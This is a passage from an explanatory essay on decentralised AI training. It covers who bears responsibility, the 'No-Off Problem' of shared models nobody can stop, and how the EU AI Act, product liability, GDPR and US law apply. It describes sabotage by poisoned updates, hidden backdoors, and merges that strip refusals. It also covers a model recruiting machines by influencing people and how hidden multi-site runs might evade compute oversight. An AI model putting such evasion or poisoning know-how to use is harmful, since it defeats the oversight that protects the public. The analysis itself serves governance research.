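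Thompson answers part of this by arguing that a court can fine an organisation, and the public can condemn it, whether or not it is a moral agent. That works for a foundation or a consortium, but not if there is no organisation. He also warns against holding only the organisation responsible. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individuals, and critics accused it of a "no fault" theory of government.

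Thompson proposes assigning responsibility in advance. An organisation would appoint specific people to watch for faults in its structure and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglected this duty, everyone would know whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. A shared training run could have someone appointed to approve each release, with access to all the records and the authority to halt training.

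This person risks becoming a scapegoat. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Thompson therefore wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these aims conflict, because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. I think appointing someone in advance is still the most practical of the four approaches for a shared run, provided the job comes with real power. It makes at least one person answerable without anyone having to trace thousands of updates, and it doesn't excuse a saboteur like Ana.

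### When punishing someone changes nothing

Finding out who is to blame for a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily fix the model. Hu and Rong distinguish two gaps in the governance of decentralised AI. In an accountability gap, no identifiable person or organisation can be held responsible. In an incapacitation gap, the responsible person or organisation can be identified but can't change or stop the system.

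Hu and Rong's main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides who sent cryptocurrency to whom. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept running. For AI, they point to Spore.fun, whose agents run in sealed hardware, hold their own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and create new agents. They say the people who launched these agents can't inspect them or switch them off.

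Hu and Rong argue that either gap is enough to defeat governance that works by giving people rules. Their own evidence supports a weaker claim. Sanctions did not remove Tornado Cash from the blockchain, but they sharply reduced the money passing through it because intermediaries complied. Hu and Rong also place INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B at the most decentralised end of training, although identifiable companies coordinated both, so the accountability gap in those runs mainly concerns their contributors. The incapacitation gap exists wherever the coordinator has published the weights.

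Hu and Rong propose governing through protocols, technical rules that constrain every participating machine without relying on voluntary compliance. They discuss two draft standards for AI agents on Ethereum. Under ERC-8004, an agent that isn't on a public register can't build a reputation or be discovered by others. ERC-8183 withholds payment for a job until an evaluator has confirmed the result. By analogy, a training protocol could refuse updates from machines without a valid credential, as the Pluralis-8B network does, and withhold payment until independent testers have approved a checkpoint.

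Whoever writes such rules has a lot of power, so Hu and Rong set four ethical conditions:

- Legitimacy: the authors of the protocol need some recognised authority to make its rules. Voting with tokens is a weak basis for this, because it favours the rich and excludes anyone without tokens.
- Contestability: people must be able to challenge and revise the rules, for example through an upgrade process or rules that expire.
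- Transparency: outsiders must be able to understand what the protocol does and what trade-offs it makes, which takes more than publishing the code.
- Non-domination: no designer, wealthy token-holder or powerful operator may use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

They accept that no existing proposal meets all four. They also warn that agents may move to networks with looser rules, but think this is easier to manage than anonymous users because relatively few people build the underlying networks. A shared model's protocol can check a signature automatically, but it can't detect dangerous heating advice unless somebody has written a test for it. The protocol also has no effect on a copy of the weights that someone runs elsewhere.

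### The No-Off Problem

Some people who want to build decentralised AI also worry about a model that nobody can switch off. Long (2024) wrote about this problem in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* while at Pluralis Research, the company that later trained Pluralis-8B. Long imagines networks in which people supply computing power in return for part-ownership of the model. Unlike a company's servers, which a few people can switch off, a shared model would keep running as long as enough machines to hold it stayed online.

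This is harder to stop if the model is valuable, because owners who leave lose income and newcomers have a reason to replace them. Long also considers a model that could recruit more machines by influencing people, and notes that it would not need to be self-aware to do so.

As an emergency measure, outsiders who judged a training run to be dangerous could sabotage it by joining repeatedly and sending bad gradients until it failed. This might be very expensive, but it would be possible if the network checked only some of the work. If every contributor had to prove its work, and the proofs were almost perfectly reliable and took little computation, the attack would fail. Long thinks the only remaining option might then be physical, such as disrupting communications. Better verification would protect a run both from saboteurs like Ana and from people with a good reason to stop it. This kind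 of sabotage wouldn't stop a finished model.

Long nonetheless argues that decentralised training reduces the overall risk, for four main reasons:

- Ownership would be spread among many people and countries, so a few companies could not decide what everybody's AI tutor teaches.
- Developers would have less reason to race one another, because they could achieve more by pooling their computing power.
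- The training data and methods would be public, which would remove the risk of hidden poisoning.
- Nobody could take the weights away and strip out the safeguards.

The argument about ownership is the most persuasive, and Kryś and colleagues also list less concentrated power as a possible benefit. The claim about racing looks weaker now that several companies run separate decentralised projects. The claim about poisoning is wrong as it stands. Covenant-72B's training text was public, but 250 poisoned documents would be easy to miss in a trillion tokens, and a person can't see a hidden trait by reading lists of numbers.

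The scale Long hopes for would also make the No-Off Problem worse. To show how much power payment can attract, Long compares Bitcoin mining, which used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, with 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would use 0.24 gigawatts. Mining machines can't train language models, but if a shared training run attracted 70 times as much power as those chips use, the resulting model could be far more dangerous without an off-switch. Long calls the No-Off Problem the most significant long-term risk of the approach and doesn't offer a dependable solution.

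### Models that nobody can take away

Long's fourth argument depends on keeping the full weights from every participant. Each machine would hold one slice of the model, and users would have to send their questions through the network. Long calls a model unextractable if no group of participants can obtain a usable copy without using more computing power than training it from scratch would take. The aim is partly commercial, since part-ownership would be worth little if somebody could copy the model and run it more cheaply. Pluralis-8B wasn't unextractable, because Pluralis had machines in every stage.

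The table compares an unextractable model with the alternatives.

| | Who can stop it? | Who can copy it? | Who can repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on a company's servers | The company | The company | The company, for every user |
| Published weights | Nobody, once copies have spread | Anyone | Anyone, but only their own copy |
| Unextractable shared model | Enough of the people holding it | Nobody, if the protection works | The network, for every user |

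Stopping an unextractable model may take fewer people than it seems. Suppose the model has seven slices with twenty holders each. If all twenty holders of one slice leave and delete their copies, the model can't run, even if the other 120 stay. But seven people, one for each slice, could in principle keep it running after the other 133 had left. Whether a group can stop the model therefore depends heavily on who holds which slice and whether anybody has kept backups.

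If the network agreed to correct the charcoal advice, every user would get the corrected version at once, whereas with published weights, old copies could remain on strangers' laptops. But the firm that built the household assistant could no longer retrain the model itself. It would have to persuade the network's owners to make the correction, and they might refuse if it reduced their income. The family's lawyer also couldn't have an independent expert examine the weights unless the network had a procedure for allowing it.

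### Could a state find a run and stop it?

Governments often plan to oversee powerful AI through computing hardware, because large data centres are hard to hide. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could divide one training run among several cloud providers, so that none of them sees the whole run. INTELLECT-1's machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which makes such a run harder to recognise from its network traffic. But Kryś and colleagues still think hardware matters, because training over slow connections doesn't reduce the number of chips needed.

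Rahman (2026), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated what it would cost to hide a large training run. The study simulates a wealthy developer that has up to about two years to finish the run, using many small sites with ordinary internet connections. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100 chips, the limit above which a proposed treaty would require registration.

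| Training computation (operations) | Sites | Hardware cost (US dollars) | Efficient central run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 2 | 1.6 million | $1.3\times10^{24}$ |
| $10^{25}$ | 34 | 31 million | $6.4\times10^{24}$ |
| $3.8\times10^{25}$ (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 441 million | $1.2\times10^{25}$ |
| $10^{26}$ | 4,706 | 3.8 billion | $2.1\times10^{25}$ |

The last column is much smaller for the biggest runs because of two kinds of waste, which Rahman represents with two factors:

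$$C_{\text{quality}}=C_{\text{raw}}\times\eta\times\chi$$

Here $C_{\text{raw}}$ is all the computation the machines do. The factor $\eta$ covers losses from training at separate sites, where copies of the model drift apart and the sites have to compress what they send. The factor $\chi$ covers the loss from training too small a model on too much text, which happens because each site has limited memory. For the largest run in the table, $\eta$ is 0.39 and $\chi$ is 0.21, so a well-planned central run could match it with about 8 per cent of the computation. That is $2.1\times10^{25}$ operations, about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, though better training methods now get more out of the same amount.

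The figures for the biggest runs are uncertain because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The estimates for small runs are more reliable and more worrying, since many organisations could afford 1.6 million dollars.

Rahman considers limits on internet speed impractical and expects traffic monitoring to be easy to evade. The study recommends several other measures, which work best together:

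- A register of AI chips, with technology that confirms where each chip is. Hidden runs waste computation, so they need more chips than central ones.
- Rewards and protection for whistleblowers. A run with hundreds of sites needs many staff, and any of them could report it.
- Registration of sites with a lot of memory as well as those with a lot of computing power. This would raise the cost of a hidden run of $10^{25}$ operations by about half.
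- Inspections at short notice, like those the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites, along with ordinary investigation of large purchases.

Rahman expects the chip register and the whistleblower scheme to work less well against a state than against a company. Some of the technology is also years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

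The developer Rahman describes is trying to hide, but a permissionless run has to advertise for contributors, so a government could usually find it by reading its website. The proposed treaty would also have required Covenant-72B's peers to register their hardware, because each needed eight B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s. The run used $4.8\times10^{23}$ operations, so it would have been subject to monitoring but below the treaty's limit of $10^{24}$. None of the consumer graphics cards used in Pluralis-8B would have required registration on its own.

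A state could have stopped either run by ordering the coordinator to shut it down. In a network without a coordinator, the state would have to reach many contributors at once, perhaps in several countries, because training with newer methods can continue after losing some machines. Once somebody has published the weights, stopping the training achieves nothing. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large model for many people still takes specialised chips, usually in big data centres, so a government could close a large service. That would protect the service's customers, but not somebody who had already copied a small enough model to a laptop.

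## What the law says about jointly trained models

A government may be unable to stop a model once people have copied it to their own computers, but a court can still order somebody to pay for the harm it causes. Very little law mentions shared training, so courts and regulators have to fit the people involved into existing categories, such as "provider", "manufacturer", "controller" and "partner". As of December 2026, most of these categories fit those who publish or sell a model far better than those who helped train it.

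### Who is the provider under the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for large models on the "provider". Under the current definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, a provider develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They postponed many rules for high-risk systems but did not change this definition.

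The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) directly address jointly developed models. If a consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then markets the model, the provider is usually the coordinator, but in some cases it is the consortium itself. A website that only hosts the model file is not the provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

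Covenant AI would be the provider of Covenant-72B because it coordinated the training and published the model. The peers would have no duties under this part of the Act. In a run with no coordinator, the peers as a group might be the provider. The definition includes any "other body", but it is unclear whether strangers who share only a protocol count as a body, or whom the Commission would fine.

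The provider's duties depend on how much computation went into the model. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. For ordinary language models, the Commission accepts the estimate $C\approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. (The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out the gradient.) For the two runs:

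$$C_{\text{Covenant-72B}}\approx 6\times(72\times10^{9})\times(1.1\times10^{12})\approx 4.8\times10^{23}$$

$$C_{\text{Pluralis-8B}}\approx 6\times(8.6\times10^{9})\times(5\times10^{11})\approx 2.6\times10^{22}$$

Training Covenant-72B took nearly five times the computation needed to reach the first threshold and about a twentieth of that needed to reach the second, so it is probably a general-purpose model without systemic risk. Training Pluralis-8B took only about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the first threshold, so the Act's rules for general-purpose models probably don't apply to it. Pluralis would have to train it on another 1.4 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Computation depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a smaller model can be over the threshold. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters, a fourteenth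 as many as Pluralis-8B, but is over the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The threshold is only a guide, and an unusually capable model below it can still count as general-purpose.

Providers of general-purpose models normally have four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The first two duties and the representative fall away for an open-source model without systemic risk, on these conditions:

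- The licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model.
- The weights, the architecture and information about use are public. That information has to cover the model's capabilities and limitations.
- Nobody has to pay for the model, whether in money or in personal data.

Covenant-72B's Apache licence meets the first condition. The third is less certain, because Covenant AI earned its income from the tokens that the Bittensor network issued. But the Commission's examples of monetisation involve charging users, showing them advertisements or collecting their data, and Covenant AI didn't need to do any of these to give the weights away. If the exemption applies, Covenant AI still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. An investigator could learn from the summary which collections of text the team used, but not which peer sent which update.

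Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to recall a model. Neither a fine nor a recall compensates the family with carbon monoxide poisoning, and the guidelines expressly leave liability to other laws.

### A merge that uses almost no computation

Someone who modifies another party's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the original training computation. Its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

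For Covenant-72B, a third of the original training computation is about $1.6\times10^{23}$ operations, enough to train on about 370 billion more tokens. The fine-tuning that turned it into an assistant used about 1.3 per cent of the original computation. If an outside firm had done that fine-tuning, it could have decided how the assistant talks to people about charcoal grills without becoming the provider of the model. The Commission expects large changes to need a lot of computation and admits that few modifications currently meet its test. Experiments with poisoned data and model merging suggest this expectation is wrong for dispositions, which can change a great deal with very little training.

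Merging two models of Covenant-72B's size by averaging their weights takes roughly 140 billion operations, about a trillionth of the one-third threshold. A person could remove most of a model's refusals by merging it with an "uncensored" model and stay far below the threshold. However, the threshold is only an indicator, so the Commission could argue that a particular merge significantly changed the model's capabilities or its systemic risk.

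The Commission counts computation differently when deciding whether a merged model poses systemic risk, because it then includes the computation used to train the parent models. If two parents took $6\times10^{24}$ operations each, the merged model's total would be $1.2\times10^{25}$, which is over the limit even though neither parent was. If both parents were fine-tuned from the same base model, the total would be barely more than $6\times10^{24}$ if the base counts only once, but the guidelines' rule on merging doesn't settle whether it does. The rules may also leave no one responsible for the safety work, since whoever merged the models is probably not the provider under the one-third test, and the parents' developers didn't make or publish the merged model.

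The firm that sells the household assistant is in a clearer position because it is the provider of an AI system, a finished product built on a model. In the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hotel that puts the assistant in its rooms. A general household assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the firm's main duty would be to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Stricter rules apply to, for example, a health service that builds a high-risk medical system on a shared model. It needs a written agreement with the model's supplier about information and technical access. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

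### One family's claim for compensation

The EU's new law on defective products, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives injured people a right to compensation even if nobody was careless. EU countries apply it through their own national laws. Suppose a mother called Marta bought the household assistant in an EU country in January 2027, soon after its launch. Her claim would go roughly as follows:

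1. She checks that the law covers the assistant. It applies to products first marketed after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 moved the date.) Software counts as a product, whether it runs on her own device or over a network.
2. She shows the damage. Carbon monoxide poisoning is a personal injury, so she can claim for medical bills and lost income, and for pain if national law allows it.
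3. She argues that the assistant was defective because it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. A warning that "answers may contain mistakes" doesn't make an unsafe product safe.
4. She asks the court to make the firm disclose its evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
5. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the firm can try to disprove it.
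6. If she wins, the firm pays. Its terms of service can't exclude its liability to her.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explains in its introductory notes that a claimant can benefit from the easier standard of proof without describing how an AI system works inside. This removes much of the attribution problem. Marta doesn't need to know whether the advice came from Ana's update in round 4,000 or from thirty contributors' camping stories, because she is suing over the finished product.

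The firm can't reduce what it owes Marta by blaming Ana, since a third party's wrongdoing doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. It could blame Marta for lighting charcoal indoors, and a court might reduce her compensation. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time. That defence looks weak for ordinary bad advice, which a tester could have found by asking about power cuts, but stronger for a hidden backdoor like the one Chen and colleagues planted.

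Her case has another difficulty, mostly unrelated to shared training. The law covers software but not information, so nobody can use it to sue over the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied the older product liability law to an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for aching joints. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

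The firm would compare its assistant to that newspaper. Marta's lawyer could answer that the firm sold a program that composes advice for each user, and that the European Parliament and Council wanted software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. They also wrote that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Marta's reading seems better, because producing answers is what a chatbot does. But no court has decided the point under the new law, which does not yet apply.

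### Who else could Marta sue?

A model inside a product is a component, and the maker of a defective component is normally liable alongside the maker of the product. Marta could then claim the full amount from either, and whichever paid could try to recover some of it from the other. However, the law excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Parliament and Council state in the law's notes that contributing to such software doesn't count as putting it on the market, and that a firm that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software even though the software's developer is not.

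The small foundation from the earlier example and its forty contributors would therefore probably owe Marta nothing. Lawmakers chose this rule to protect research and volunteer work. It also gives the firm a strong reason to test a free model before selling it. But if the firm goes bankrupt, Marta may have nobody to claim from. EU countries can set up compensation funds for such cases, but they don't have to. If Marta had downloaded the foundation's model herself, there would have been no firm to claim from.

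A coordinator that runs its project as a business is in a different position. Charging for a model is clearly commercial, and supplying it for free can be too. A court could plausibly decide either way about Covenant AI, which gave away its weights but earned tokens.

Paid contributors to a commercial run are harder to classify. A lawyer could describe an update as an intangible component, or a dataset as a raw material. But then Marta would have to show that this particular update was defective, which raises the same difficulties as tracing. The maker of a component is also not liable if the defect came from the product manufacturer's instructions, and an honest peer like Chloe did exactly what the coordinator told her.

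Someone who merges models and markets the result becomes its manufacturer if the merge "substantially modifies" the product, regardless of how much computation it took. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker hadn't foreseen, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A merge that removed most of a model's refusals could easily qualify. A company that sold such a merge would be liable for it, but a hobbyist who shared one for free would normally fall outside the law.

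The host is the least likely target of a claim. A distributor becomes liable only if Marta asks it to identify a responsible party in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if it lets consumers buy from traders and presents the product in a way that makes people think the marketplace itself supplies it. A site where strangers upload free models under their own account names rarely meets both conditions.

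Marta could also sue a saboteur like Ana under ordinary national law for deliberately causing harm, but she would have to find Ana first. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

### Personal data in federated training

A shared model can also harm people by revealing private facts, such as a patient's diagnosis. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the main responsibility on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Parties that decide this together are joint controllers and must agree on who does what. Each can be liable to the victim for all the damage unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way.

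The Court of Justice has interpreted joint control broadly. In 2018 it held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller of notes that its members took while preaching from door to door, even if it never saw them. In 2024 it reached a similar conclusion about IAB Europe, an advertising association that had written its members' rules for recording users' consent. But in 2019 the court set a limit, holding that an online shop with a Facebook "Like" button shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

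Hospitals that plan a federated model together are therefore likely to be joint controllers of the training, even though each keeps its own records. The coordinator may also be a joint controller, although it receives only updates. Under the reasoning of the 2019 case, a hospital would not automatically be responsible for a company's later use of the finished model for something else. Gboard users decide nothing about the training, so Google is the obvious controller.

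Permissionless training runs do not fit the GDPR well. Covenant-72B's peers processed web text as Covenant AI prescribed, and that text almost certainly contained some personal data. This makes the peers look like "processors", who handle data on a controller's behalf. The GDPR requires a binding contract between a controller and its processors, and it is hard to see how a coordinator could enforce one against someone known only by a blockchain identifier.

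The finished weights may be personal data as well. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that somebody could extract the data. If extraction is likely, anyone who hosts or merges the model may have duties too.

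### Developers and negligence in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", defined as persons who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computation. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025 brought its definitions close to California's.

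The threshold is about 210 times the computation used for Covenant-72B and nearly 4,000 times that used for Pluralis-8B, so these runs do not make either coordinator a frontier developer. Starting a large enough run would probably make a coordinator one, even if strangers owned all the machines. A peer that supplied a small share of the computation probably would not qualify. Both laws address catastrophes, which in California include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and neither lets an injured user sue for compensation.

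In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such state laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so a developer would be unwise to ignore either the order or the state laws.

If Marta lived in California, she would probably rely on negligence. She would have to show that somebody owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury. She might succeed against a firm that skipped obvious safety tests. A claim against the contributors would be much harder, because she couldn't show which of them had caused the advice. California's courts have made two well-known exceptions for victims in that position:

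- In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and one of them hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which, so the court held both liable unless one could prove his innocence.
- In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), a woman blamed her tumours on a drug that her mother had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell which company had made the pills. The court allowed her to claim from the manufacturers according to their shares of the market.

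Neither exception fits a shared training run well. Both hunters had been careless, whereas most contributors have done nothing wrong. The drug companies all made the same drug, but updates differ, so a tenth of the updates could contain all of the poison or none of it.

American courts have also been reluctant to treat advice as a product. In Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on it. Courts may treat chatbots differently. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a mother sued over her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed, though not claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also let her sue Google as an alleged component maker, because she claimed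 that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. A foundation that only publishes weights does less than Google allegedly did. The parties settled in early 2026, so there was no final ruling.

### When members answer for the group

If a training run has no company behind it, the nearest precedents concern decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups that manage a project on a blockchain, usually by voting with tokens. Some DAO founders hoped that regulators would find nobody to sue.

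The founders of one trading platform handed control of it to the holders of its tokens, who later called themselves Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading business. In December a federal court in California accepted that the regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association and had validly delivered the papers through the website's help chat and an online forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment, imposing a penalty of $643,542 and ordering the website to be shut down. The court did not order individual token holders to pay.

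In Samuels v. Lido DAO (2024), the court went further towards holding individual members liable. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, argued that Lido DAO was a general partnership, whose partners are each personally liable for its debts. The judge, Vince Chhabria, let that claim proceed against the DAO and against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, three large investors that had allegedly helped run it. He dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint didn't show that it had done so. At that stage a judge has to assume that the alleged facts are true, so he did not decide whether anybody was a partner.

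Under California law, people who carry on a business together for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to form a partnership. Someone who is paid for a service doesn't become a partner just because the payment comes out of the profits. Covenant-72B's peers don't fit the definition of partners well, because they provided computing power in return for tokens, and there is no sign that they owned the model or voted on how to run it.

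The networks that Long has proposed, where contributors would own part of a model and share its income, look much more like partnerships. If a court agreed, Chloe could be personally liable for all of Marta's injury because she owned a small share of the model. The members could protect themselves by registering a company or another legal entity. Victims could then sue that entity, though it might not have enough money to compensate them. These DAO cases were about trading and investments, and a court might treat an AI model differently.

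The table shows how each set of rules applies to the main parties. The deployer here is the firm that sells the assistant. The last row shows where a victim or regulator might find nobody clearly liable.

| | EU AI Act | EU product liability | GDPR | SB 53 and RAISE Act | US negligence and partnership law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | No duties as a provider | Excluded in a free, non-commercial project; unclear in a paid one | Joint controller if it helps to decide why and how; otherwise perhaps a processor | Probably none | Liable if careless or malicious, and traceable; perhaps also as a co-owner |
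| Coordinator | Usually the provider, above about $10^{23}$ operations | Excluded if non-commercial; otherwise liable for a defective model | Probably a controller or joint controller | Only above $10^{26}$ operations | Liable if careless, but largely untested |
| Merger | **Unclear**; almost never reaches the one-third test | Liable if it markets a substantially modified model; free merges normally excluded | **Unclear**; depends on whether the weights contain personal data | **Unclear** for merges of very large models | Liable if careless, but largely untested |
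| Host | Not the provider | Rarely liable | **Unclear**; depends on the weights | None for hosting alone | **Unclear** |
| Deployer | Provider of the AI system | Liable, if bad advice counts as a defect | Controller of its users' data | None, unless it also trains a frontier model | Liable if careless |
| Nobody clearly liable when | There is no coordinator, or a merge uses little computation | The user downloaded a free model directly, or the firm is bankrupt | Anonymous peers have no contract with the coordinator | The run is below $10^{26}$ operations | The culprit is untraceable and nobody else was careless |
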